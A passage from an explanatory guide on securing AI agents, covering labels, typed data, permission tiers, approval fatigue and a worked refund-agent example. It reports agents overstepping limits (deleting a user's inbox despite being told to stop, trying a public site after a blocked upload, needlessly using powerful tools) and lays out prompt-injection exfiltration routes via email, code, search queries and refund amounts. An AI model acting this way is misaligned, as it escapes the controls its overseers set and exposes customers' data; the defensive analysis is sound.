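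The loss also depends on how messages travel between contexts. With five working agents and four sensitive calls per task, sending messages through a central coordinator made the loss about five percentage points higher than direct connections did. The coordinator picks up the label of everything it forwards. Direct connections avoid this but are more work to monitor, because *n* contexts that all communicate directly have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five contexts and 190 for 20.

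Even the best arrangement in the simulation still had some loss, because contexts that share a task have to pass information to each other. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone can't prevent this loss.

### Typed data

Typed data limits what one context can pass to another. The context that reads supplier pages might return only a price, a delivery time in days and a yes or no for "in stock", instead of a free-text summary. Ordinary code checks that each value has the right form before it enters the other context.

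A field with *m* possible values can carry at most log₂ *m* bits of information. A yes or no carries one bit, and a whole number below one million carries about 20. A free-text field of 200 letters and spaces can carry about 950 bits, which is more than enough for an instruction to email a contract. A price field is too small for that instruction but can still hold a false price. Typed data therefore protects the email tool better than it protects the comparison. Values from a stranger's page still need an "untrusted" label when the agent bases a decision on them.

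Typed data makes the assistant less useful when information doesn't fit the fields. If a supplier's page says that the price excludes installation, the assistant will lose that fact unless someone has created a field for it. Some tasks fit no fixed set of fields. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents may legitimately need to follow outside documentation, and strict restrictions can stop them from finishing such work. Typed data suits a price comparison much better than it suits a programming agent following an installation guide, because that agent needs the guide's instructions as text.

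### More precise labels

Researchers have also tried to identify which of its inputs the model used, so that the output needs fewer labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response is about as useful as the original and may carry a less restrictive label.

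Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, examines attention, the mechanism through which a transformer (the usual design for a language model) moves information from one part of a text to another, instead of generating the answer again. The strength of attention alone doesn't prove whether the model used an input, because models also attend strongly to things like separator marks, and an input that receives little attention can still decide the answer. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns indicate real use, and sets its threshold so that it misses only a chosen share of real flows.

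With that share set at 1 per cent, Sightline missed about 1 per cent of real flows and removed between 43.9 and 65.6 per cent of the false ones, depending on the model. It took at most 0.2 seconds per call. In a test on an agent, it removed about half of the label creep, and no attack got past a rule that blocked consequential actions with an "untrusted" label.

The guarantee holds only on average, and it assumes that new calls resemble the examples used to set the threshold. An attacker has reason to write text that doesn't resemble them. The chance of a miss also grows with the number of flows in a task. If a task has ten real flows and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one is about 10 per cent. A company might accept that risk for internal notes but keep the cautious rule for emails with attachments.

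Gregory and colleagues see a need for declassification (removing a label under controlled conditions). The supplier assistant's meeting confirmation is an easy case. If the harness uses a fixed template and takes the date and recipient directly from the employee's request, nothing from the web page can enter the message. The harness can then remove the "untrusted" label from the text, although a hidden instruction could still affect whether the assistant sends it.

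## Ranking actions and limiting what the agent may do

Even a simple agent can have dozens of risks. An organisation has to decide which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval, and which it shouldn't be able to take. Ranking the actions by impact (how bad the result would be) and likelihood shows where to begin. Each serious action then needs a limit, and someone has to test that the limit works.

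### Factors for impact and likelihood

Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework for agents, which IMDA published on 20 May 2026, lists five factors that affect impact and five that affect likelihood.

| Factor | Affects | Risk is higher when |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Impact | Errors are costly, as in financial transactions, or important business processes depend on the agent |
| Sensitive data | Impact | The agent can read personal or confidential data, especially if its memory keeps them between sessions |
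| Outside systems | Impact | The agent can send data to them or disrupt them with too many requests |
| Scope of actions | Impact | The agent can change data as well as read it, or has a broad tool such as a whole computer |
| Reversibility | Impact | Nobody can easily undo the agent's changes |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | The agent chooses its own steps instead of following a set procedure |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | The task needs many steps or difficult judgements |
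| Outside systems | Likelihood | The agent reads material that outsiders control |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | Another company supplies or runs the agent and reveals little about it |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Several agents or feedback loops interact |

IMDA wrote these factors to judge a use of an agent as a whole. Some of them, such as the provider and the complexity of the system, are the same for every action an agent takes, so they can't help rank its actions. The ranking depends mostly on sensitive data, outside systems, scope and reversibility, which differ from one action to the next.

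Reversibility needs its own entry because actions that change data differ in whether anyone can undo them. An agent that books a meeting on the wrong day can move it, but it can't recall an email from a stranger's inbox. IMDA adds that a change may be hard to reverse because of what follows from it, such as a contract or a sale. Reversibility also affects the choice of control, since a check afterwards may be enough if someone can undo the action, but an irreversible action needs a control before it happens.

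Access to outside systems appears under both headings because data can leave through it and instructions can enter through it. If the supplier assistant only sends figures to an outside auditor, the main concern is a leak. If it reads supplier pages, a hidden instruction is more likely to reach the model. With a single score for "outside access", the company couldn't tell whether to restrict who receives its data or keep text from outsiders away from its contracts.

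Multiplying the severity and likelihood scores can also mislead. On scales of 1 to 5, a catastrophic but very unlikely action (5 × 1) gets the same score as a trivial but very likely one (1 × 5). A safer rule is to place any severe, irreversible action in the strictest group whatever its likelihood, particularly if an attacker could trigger it.

### The tiers at Dayos

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, sorted actions in this way before it replaced its IT help-desk software with an agent. According to the case study in IMDA's framework, the company scored each type of support ticket on three questions:

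- If the agent gets this wrong, how bad is the result?
- Can someone undo the action?
- Is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The scores put each type of ticket in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a solution and carry it out once the user confirms, with no engineer involved; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
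| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Deploying software to live systems, changes to security or permissions | Nothing |

Mistaken password resets can do lasting damage, although Dayos argues that errors in Tier 1 do none because every action there is reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can change it again, but the impostor will still know whatever he read in the meantime. The boundary between an "access request" in Tier 1 and a "permission modification" in Tier 3 also needs a precise definition, since granting access usually changes a permission.

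The case is Dayos's own account. The company reports annual savings of $121,000 on software licences, but gives no error rates and no controlled comparison with another way of dividing the work. This is weak evidence that sorting tickets this way prevents harm, though it is good evidence that a company can do it.

### Matching controls to actions

Six kinds of control cover most entries. The examples are for the supplier assistant.

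| Control | Suitable for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tool | Actions that no task needs | Take away file deletion |
| Narrow its arguments | Useful actions with some dangerous inputs | Allow email only to approved addresses |
| Reduce the credential | Logins that permit more than the task requires | Replace the employee's login with one that can send mail but not delete or forward it |
| Require approval | Rare, serious actions that depend on context | Have a person approve each contract sent outside |
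| Cap the rate or spending | Actions that do more damage in quantity | Allow 20 emails a day, with two recipients each |
| Log only | Minor, reversible actions | Record each new draft of the price comparison |

The cap in the fifth row would cut the maximum number of deliveries from 5,000 a day to 40. It would not prevent the theft of a single contract, so the company would still need the list of approved addresses. In general, the analyst should start at the top of the table and move down only when a stricter control would stop the agent from doing its job.

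*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the access its task needs, at five levels. Three correspond to rows above: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, and which arguments it may use. The other two are how much data a tool returns to the model and how much authority an agent passes to a helper. To limit the data returned, the company could have the contract search return only titles and dates until a task needs the full text.

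IMDA describes a payroll system at the data-privacy company Terminal 3 that combines several of these controls. Before each monthly run, the company's human resources director issues the agent a new credential that specifies which employees' records it can use and the largest total it can transfer. Protected hardware does the calculations and blocks anything outside those terms. The agent sees reference codes instead of salaries and bank details, so even if it is fully deceived, it has no salary figures in its context to leak.

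After choosing the controls, the analyst scores each action again. IMDA calls the risk that remains the residual risk, and expects the organisation to decide whether it is tolerable.

### Why rules outside the model are stronger

A company could instead tell the agent in its prompt not to email strangers. This instruction makes the action less probable but leaves it in *A*(*s*ₜ), the set of available actions. If the mail server rejects such emails, the action is no longer in the set, whatever the model has read. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

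Agents can also use more powerful tools than a task needs when no one is attacking them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones. Any one of the six tools could complete the task. Six models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30 per cent of cases, and the rate for Qwen3-8B, a small model, was 64.9 per cent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent.

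Temporary faults, such as a lost connection, made this behaviour more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five cases, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Yang and colleagues found that prompt instructions had only a limited effect once such faults occurred. Real tools fail often enough for this to matter, and removing the powerful tool always prevents the escalation.

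An enforced rule still has to cover every route to the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, points out that agents try to find another path after a refusal. In an incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A rule therefore works best close to what it protects. A recipient list on the mail server applies to the email tool, the browser and any script that uses the same account, while a rule in the harness may apply only to "send_email".

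Some limits are hard to write as fixed rules. Whether a message is abusive, for example, depends on its meaning, and IMDA accepts that a model may be the best judge of such cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a second model that reviews the programming agent's riskier actions before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. But the classifier is still a model, and it lets some dangerous actions through.

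### Testing a limit

To find out whether a limit works, the analyst attempts the forbidden action, as IMDA recommends before deployment. For the rule that the supplier assistant may email only approved addresses, the test could run as follows:

1. In a test copy of the system, send a message to an approved address. If this fails, the set-up is faulty, and a later failure would prove nothing.
2. Send a message to a forbidden test address with the agent's credential but without the model.
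3. Look in the test mailbox, because an error message doesn't prove that nothing arrived.
4. Try other routes, such as the copy field, a calendar invitation, a forwarding rule and the mail website.
5. Ask the agent to send the message, first openly and then through a hidden instruction on a test page.
6. Make the approver or the approval service unavailable, and check that actions needing approval don't go ahead.

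The second step matters because the model may refuse in the fifth, and a refusal would show how the model behaved that time but not how the mail server would respond. The company should repeat the test whenever a tool, credential or model changes.

Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested limits on what an agent could read in a similar way for the property company City Developments Limited. It used seven user accounts and four areas of data, giving 28 combinations to check. From accounts with restricted access, testers gradually steered conversations towards forbidden data, such as a hotel's revenue. They compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts, which can expose a partial leak. They also supplied partly correct tool calls to see whether the agent would fill in the hidden parts.

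A fixed rule usually needs only one test for each route, but a classifier needs many because it can make a different decision each time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a commissioned test in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested with the classifier and other safeguards in place. If all the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the ten runs of an attack tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 72 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 4 per cent.

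### Official guidance

The agencies behind the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. In May 2026 they advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also ask those who deploy agents to:

- classify the agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility;
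- have designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval;
- require approval for high-impact actions, and hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it;
- issue credentials for powerful actions only when the agent needs them;
- restrict tools to an approved list of versions, and limit the agent's use of resources;
- begin with little access and autonomy, and extend them in stages;
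- test regularly whether the agent can get round its safeguards.

The first piece of advice is stricter than anything in Singapore's framework. An assistant that reads confidential contracts does sensitive work, so under the agencies' advice the company shouldn't use it, however good its controls. IMDA would let the company decide whether to accept the residual risk. The agencies' advice is easier to apply and gives companies less room to underrate risks, but it rules out many of the tasks companies want agents for.

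The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to publish a more detailed list of controls. Its catalogue SP 800-53 contains security controls for computer systems in general, and an "overlay" adapts them to one kind of system. NIST originally aimed to publish a draft of its first AI overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By January 2026 the target was April to June, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026). Under that plan, the volume on single-agent and multi-agent systems was last of five, and all five were to be final in 2027 "pending available resources".

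On 20 October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both agent overlays as proposed. (NIST renamed the project after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.) The page had a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents, so deployers have to adapt the general SP 800-53 catalogue themselves.

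### Narrow permissions and usefulness

Least privilege is easier to apply to ordinary software than to an agent, because ordinary software has a fixed function and a developer who knows what access it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* notes that a language model can perform many different functions, and that the user who sets its task may know nothing about security. A company will block some legitimate work if it allows only what it can foresee, but allowing everything the agent might need removes most of the protection.

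*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented. Even a low rate of wrongful refusal adds up over a long task. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by its own staff. If a task needs 200 such actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent. Anthropic makes this tolerable by returning the refusal to the agent, which can then look for a safer method.

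An organization can also start with narrow permissions and widen them as evidence accumulates. According to IMDA's framework, GovTech first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without MCP servers. It then developed a way to connect the agents to approved MCP servers, and let users choose a sandbox in which the agent could run some commands without asking. Because the sandbox limited what a mistaken command could reach, users had to approve fewer commands.

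### Approval fatigue

Requiring approval is meant to let the agent keep a useful action while a person stops the harmful uses. Shavit and colleagues warned, however, that people who have to answer many requests consider each one less. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they have something larger to consider.

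Anthropic also tested this directly with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) blocked it, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' block rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own projects at risk, so developers at work might be more careful. The classifier also did worse on harder material, missing 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions in Anthropic's earlier test. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

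*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a reviewer about more actions can make a system less safe, because reviewers stop a smaller share of dangerous actions as a session goes on. Suppose a tired reviewer who sees every action stops 5 per cent of the dangerous ones, and a fresh reviewer who sees only a selection stops 17 per cent of the dangerous ones in it. The selection then needs to include only 5 ÷ 17, or about 29 per cent, of all dangerous actions for the fresh reviewer to stop as many. Even a crude filter could include that share, though stopping 5 per cent of dangerous actions is a very low standard.

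Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action individually. Others first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but about 60 per cent of the actions that exceeded the request went through, compared with about 40 per cent when participants approved each action.

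The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they wrote. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group. The two groups' systems differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show exactly why the rules did worse. It suggests that an organisation should set the clearest cases to "never" in advance rather than leave users to decide them one at a time.

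People also approve actions because the approval prompt contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

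*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an approver sometimes needs information that the action itself doesn't contain. When the supplier assistant proposes to copy a contract to an "archive" address, the address may look harmless, so the approver needs to know that it came from a stranger's web page. A useful approval prompt would therefore show the recipient, the attachment, the origin of the address and whether anyone can undo the action. Tencent's coding agent does part of this by explaining complex commands in plain language, including their side effects.

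IMDA suggests detecting fatigue by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate could mean that the reviewer is careless or that the agent rarely errs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and not letting people approve work from which they benefit. An organisation can also use Anthropic's method of occasionally inserting a dangerous-looking request that can't take effect. The share of these requests that reviewers reject is a direct estimate of how much protection their approval provides.

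## Worked example for a customer-refund agent

In this example, an online shop sells kitchen equipment and uses an agent to answer refund requests. The shop, prices and volumes are invented. About 400 tickets arrive each day, and the agent grants a refund in about 100 of them, for $40 on average. Customers have 30 days to return an item, and the shop pays the refund once the parcel reaches its warehouse.

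The agent has eight tools: read_ticket, search_web, lookup_customer, read_policy, write_memory_note, issue_refund, send_email and run_python. It searches the web for product recalls and delivery strikes, and it calculates partial refunds in Python, which has network access. A refund can go only to the card used to pay for the order, and it includes no free text.

### The inventory

The table is the analyst's first draft, with one row for each phase except "decide", which has no tools. The last entry for search_web is wrong, which affects the count of data theft routes below.

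| Phase | Tools | What comes in | What changes or goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the ticket | read_ticket | Text from anyone with an account | Nothing |
| Load the shop's records | lookup_customer, read_policy | Any customer's name, addresses, orders and last four card digits; the refund policy; notes from earlier tickets, which load automatically | Nothing |
| Search the web | search_web, which accepts words or a full web address | Text from strangers' pages | Nothing |
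| Run code | run_python | Results and error messages | Any data, to any internet address |
| Save notes and send email | write_memory_note, send_email | Confirmations | Notes that every later ticket loads; messages to any address |
| Pay refunds | issue_refund | The payment company's reply | Money, to the original card |

Refunds have their own phase because the payment company, not the shop, runs the refund service. The credential behind lookup_customer can read the whole customer database, although each ticket is about one customer.

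### The four questions for each tool

The analyst starts with four hazards:

- **H1:** a refund that isn't due is on its way to a card.
- **H2:** a customer hasn't received a refund that is due.
- **H3:** a customer's data is where an outsider can obtain it.
- **H4:** the agent's memory contains a false note.

Four STPA questions about eight tools make 32 prompts. These are the answers for issue_refund:

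| Could it cause a hazard if the agent... | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| does not give the command? | The agent issues no refund although the warehouse has recorded a return made within 30 days | H2 |
| gives it? | The agent refunds an order that the shop has already refunded, or refunds more than the customer paid | H1 |
| gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The agent issues the refund before the parcel reaches the warehouse | H1 |
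| stops it too soon or continues it too long? | Not applicable, because a refund is a single command with no duration | none |

The *STPA Handbook*, an engineering manual for the method, advises analysts to check every "not applicable" before accepting it. That answer is correct here because issuing a refund twice already comes under the second question. It would no longer be correct if the shop began paying refunds in instalments.

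The handbook also recommends asking whether a command's quantity could be too large or too small. The refund that exceeds the price came from this question, which also gives a case for H2, a refund smaller than the amount due.

Each entry describes what is actually true, as the handbook requires, and not what the agent believes. For example, "the agent issues a refund before the parcel reaches the warehouse" gives a rule that the refund service can check against the warehouse's records. The service couldn't check a rule based on "the agent issues a refund when it wrongly thinks the parcel has arrived", because that rule depends on the agent's beliefs.

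The other seven tools need shorter answers:

| Tool | The agent doesn't use it | The agent uses it in the wrong context | The agent uses it too early or too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | A valid claim goes unanswered (H2) | The ticket contains a hidden instruction to pay (H1) | The customer withdraws the claim after the agent reads it (H1) |
| search_web | The agent misses a recall that entitles the customer to a refund (H2) | A page tells the agent to approve the claim (H1) | The agent searches only after refusing the claim (H2) |
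| lookup_customer | The agent pays without checking the order (H1) | The agent reads the record of someone who didn't write the ticket (H3) | The agent reads the record before yesterday's refund appears in it (H1) |
| read_policy | The agent follows a rule from a web page instead (H1) | The agent reads the policy for another country (H1, H2) | The policy changes between the reading and the payment (H1) |
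| write_memory_note | The agent keeps no record of repeated false claims (H1) | The agent saves a customer's claim as a shop rule (H4) | The agent notes a refund as paid before the payment company accepts it (H4) |
| send_email | The agent never asks for a missing photo, and a valid claim lapses (H2) | The agent sends one customer's address to another (H3) | The agent announces a refund that the payment company then rejects (H2) |
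| run_python | The agent guesses a part refund (H1, H2) | The agent runs code copied from a ticket (H3) | The agent calculates before the whole order has loaded (H2) |

The fourth question applies only to run_python, because a script that stops halfway through an order can return a total that is too low (H2). The 32 prompts therefore yield 25 answers that each include at least one unsafe action, and seven entries that were checked and marked "not applicable".

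Four of the tools only read data, and STPA would normally treat what they return as feedback. Asking the questions about them anyway accounts for 16 of the 32 prompts, but it shows early where the agent could act on missing or outdated information.

### Counting sequences and routes

A typical refund takes six calls: the agent reads the ticket, looks up the customer, reads the policy, calculates the amount, pays it and sends an email. With eight tools and up to six calls, the number of possible sequences is

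8 + 8² + 8³ + 8⁴ + 8⁵ + 8⁶ = 299,592

This ignores arguments. At one minute each, reviewing the sequences would take 208 days without a break.

The analyst counts routes for data theft instead. A route combines one tool for each of Willison's three conditions: untrusted text, private data and an outward channel. Tickets and web pages bring in text from outsiders, and lookup_customer reads private data. According to the first draft, only send_email and run_python send data out. The analyst leaves out issue_refund because an attacker can't choose the card or attach a message. The count is

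2 × 1 × 2 = 4

In one of these routes, the agent reads a web page containing instructions to look up a customer and email the record to a stranger. In another, it reads a ticket containing instructions to use a Python script to send the record to the stranger's server.

### Search as an outward channel

The first draft lists no data leaving through search_web, but the agent's search queries send data out, as the supplier assistant's do. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle burned her hand, and the agent searches for "Maria Olsen Bergen kettle burn refund". The search company then has her name, city and injury, although the search needed only the kettle's model. The analyst could have found this by applying the handbook's question about excessive quantities to the query as well as the refund.

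The mistake is easy to make because searching looks like reading. OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* classes the search and fetch tools on a company's own data servers as read-only, and OpenAI's research models don't support human approval for them. The guide also describes how a search can leak data. An agent reads a sales contact's record, then searches the web for background on the contact's company. A page in the results contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to put the contact's name and email address in its next query.

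Because search_web also accepts full web addresses, an attacker could instead have the agent open an address on the attacker's server with the data included in it. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tried this against a range of models in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* and succeeded in between 0 and 72.4 per cent of attempts, depending on the model.

Queries can also reveal private data when nobody has planted an instruction. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave research agents questions that required both company documents and the web. They gave a second language model only the web queries and had it try to infer what the documents contained. In one example, an agent searches twice for a supermarket's growth in online traffic in 2020. Its next query, on a different subject, includes the figure 15 per cent. The three queries together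 reveal that the supermarket's online traffic grew by 15 per cent, although no single query includes that fact.

The observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0 per cent of runs with one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Gurung and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke leaks, so a refund agent would probably leak less often. Instructions to protect private data had inconsistent effects across models.

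The corrected list has three outward channels, and the count becomes

2 × 1 × 3 = 6

One of the two additional routes starts from a ticket and the other from a web page. Both pass through the customer's record and end with a search. The route that starts from a web page uses search_web twice, first to bring in the instruction and then to send out the data.

### Applying the limits

The model may not refuse such instructions. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) found that, in banking tasks, most agents refused to reveal passwords but could still leak personal data they had seen during the task. A customer record is this kind of data, so the shop applies three limits outside the model. The table compares the first draft with the corrected list after each limit.

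| Limits in force | Channels left, first draft | Routes, first draft | Channels left, corrected list | Routes, corrected list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | email, Python | 4 | email, Python, search | 6 |
| 1. No network for run_python | email | 2 | email, search | 4 |
| 2. Also one customer record per ticket, and email only to the address in it | none | 0 | search | 2 |
| 3. Also stored pages instead of live search | none | 0 | none | 0 |

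The first limit stops scripts from contacting any server, including DNS servers. The agent can still calculate partial refunds, because the order data is already in its prompt and it can copy the prices into the script.

The second limit must restrict both which record the agent can read and whom it can email. If the agent could email only the ticket's author but could read any record, an attacker could file a ticket and have someone else's record sent to his own address. Restricting only the record would still let instructions on a web page cause the agent to email that record to a stranger. The harness therefore selects the record from the account that filed the ticket and fills in the email address, so the model can choose neither.

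With these two limits in place, an analyst working from the first draft would report no routes and might approve the agent, but two routes remain. The more serious one is a stranger's web page that tells the agent to search for an address containing the customer's details. It could affect every customer whose ticket leads the agent to that page. The other is an instruction that a customer plants in his own ticket, which lets him steal only his own record unless he has taken over someone else's account.

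The third limit replaces live search with an index of pages that the shop has stored on its own servers, so the queries no longer leave the company. A scheduled program collects the pages, and the agent can't request new ones. If the index fetched missing pages on request, the agent could again send data out in a web address.

Commercial products offer something similar. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation lists three modes: live (the default), cached and disabled. According to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, Lockdown Mode limits browsing to cached pages so that no live requests leave OpenAI's network. The provider still receives the queries, but if it also runs the shop's model, it already receives the customer's record in the prompt, so the data reaches nobody new.

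Stored pages make the agent less useful. OpenAI warns that the coverage and freshness of its cached pages vary, and that its offline search can't retrieve a page outside the index. The refund agent could miss a recall that a manufacturer announced this morning. So the shop's program collects manufacturers' recall pages every hour and other pages once a week.

One of the two alternatives the shop considered was to keep live browsing and check each address before the agent opens it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites isn't enough, because a trusted site can redirect the request elsewhere. OpenAI instead lets its agents open an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. Anthropic restricts Claude's page-fetching tool to addresses that the user typed or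 a search returned, but Willison (2026) reports that Ayush Paul found a gap in this design. Neither check would stop the agent from putting a customer's name in an ordinary search query.

The other alternative, from OpenAI's guide for developers, is to do the public research first and then open the private data in a second run without web access. This works well when the ticket gives the product's exact model. But many customers write only "the kettle I bought in May", so the agent has to read the order before it knows what to search for.

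### What the zero does not prove

The final count of 0 covers only the sources and channels on the corrected list, which still omits at least two routes.

The first uses image links, as in the supplier assistant's replies. The refund agent emails only the customer, but when she opens the email, her mail program may load an image from the attacker's server through a link that could contain her home address. PromptArmor, a security company, describes a similar leak through chat applications such as Slack and Telegram, which can fetch a link to prepare a preview before anyone clicks it. Listing this channel would raise the count from 0 to 2, one route for each source of untrusted text.

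The other passes through memory. The agent might save one customer's address in a note that it loads for every later ticket. An attacker could then file a ticket asking for the contents of the notes, and the agent could email them to him without breaking the rule on recipients. Notes from earlier tickets are therefore a source of private data, but the first draft listed only lookup_customer.

Even issue_refund can carry a little information. A refund of up to $500 can be any of 50,000 amounts, counted to the cent, so the amount can carry about 15.6 bits, more than the 13.3 needed for the last four digits of a card. If a note contained those digits for another customer's card, an attacker with a large enough order could get the agent to refund him an amount that encoded them.

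A more rigorous check would have the same limitation. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent with three tools in Alloy, a language for logical models. Alloy's checker examined every sequence of calls up to a set length and found no violation once the safety rules were in force. This method covers the order of calls, which multiplying sources by channels does not. But a model of the refund agent based on the first draft would omit the outward flow from search_web, so the checker would have approved the design after two limits were added.

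The count also assumes that each limit works, so the shop has to attempt the forbidden actions in a test copy. The count covers only data theft, but a hidden instruction in a stored page can still reach the model and affect its decisions. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page gives the same warning about cached pages.

### Ranking the remaining risks

The analyst estimates what the other risks would cost in a year if the shop added no further controls. The shop has no record of such failures yet, so the frequencies are guesses that it should replace after the first few months.

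| Rank | Risk | Estimated yearly cost | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong refunds | 4 a day at $40 each: $58,400 | Rarely, because the customer already has the money |
| 2 | False notes in memory | One a year, causing 10 wrong refunds a day for 30 days: $12,000 | The note, yes; the refunds, rarely |
| 3 | Refusals of valid claims | One a day at $40: $14,600, which customers lose | Yes, by paying later |
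| 4 | Emails that promise too much | 10 a year at $40 each: $400 | Usually, with a correction |

Wrong refunds rank first because everyone who writes a ticket has a reason to exaggerate and needs no technical skill to do it. Refusals have a higher estimated cost than false notes but rank below them because the shop can still pay a refused refund when the customer complains.

A false note is less likely, but it can affect many customers. For example, a ticket might lead the agent to save the rule "kettles need no return". The estimated cost depends mainly on how long the note goes unnoticed. A review after seven days instead of 30 would reduce that cost from $12,000 to $2,800.

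### The final permissions

The shop adds controls for these risks and closes the gaps in email and memory:

| Tool | Final permission |
|---|---|
| read_ticket | Read the current ticket only |
| search_web | Search the stored pages; make no live requests |
| lookup_customer | Read the record of the account that filed the ticket |
| read_policy | Read the version in force that day |
| write_memory_note | Fill in fixed fields, such as the date and outcome of a claim, with no free text; load the note only in the same customer's later tickets |
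| issue_refund | Pay up to $100 without approval, never more than the price paid less earlier refunds, and only after the warehouse records the return; stop at $6,000 a day in total |
| send_email | Write to the address in the record, in plain text with no images or web addresses |
| run_python | Run for up to 30 seconds in an empty container with no network or credentials, which the harness deletes after each ticket |

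The refund service enforces the conditions on issue_refund, so they apply even if text in a ticket leads the model to treat a parcel as having arrived. A person decides on refunds above $100 and on claims without a return, such as those for goods that arrived broken. The shop expects about ten such cases a day, few enough for someone to read each ticket properly. The daily limit is one and a half times a normal day's refunds, so a busy day shouldn't reach it.

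The restrictions on notes keep one customer's data out of another customer's ticket, so the agent can't leak that data through the refund amount either. They also prevent the agent from saving a rule about kettles, because no field accepts one. The agent could still record a false outcome for a single customer, so an employee checks a sample of notes each week.

These permissions restrict what the agent does, but some hazards come from what it fails to do. Doshi and colleagues propose a "mustlist" of required actions alongside the usual lists of blocked and permitted ones. In their calendar example, the agent must notify every attendee after it moves a meeting. The shop's harness likewise requires exactly one email to the customer after each accepted refund. It also sends an employee any ticket that the agent hasn't resolved within two days, because a valid claim that the agent ignored would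 otherwise trigger no rule.

Some customers get worse service under these permissions. A man who received a kettle as a gift has no order for it under his own account, so the agent can't look up the purchase, and he has to wait for an employee.

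## Open-ended and changing tools

The refund agent has only eight tools. One of them, issue_refund, pays money to a known card, and the analyst could ask about each way it might go wrong. Another, run_python, runs any program the model writes, so its single line in the inventory covers more actions than anyone could list. Even a careful inventory goes out of date when a tool changes.

### Arguments that amount to programs

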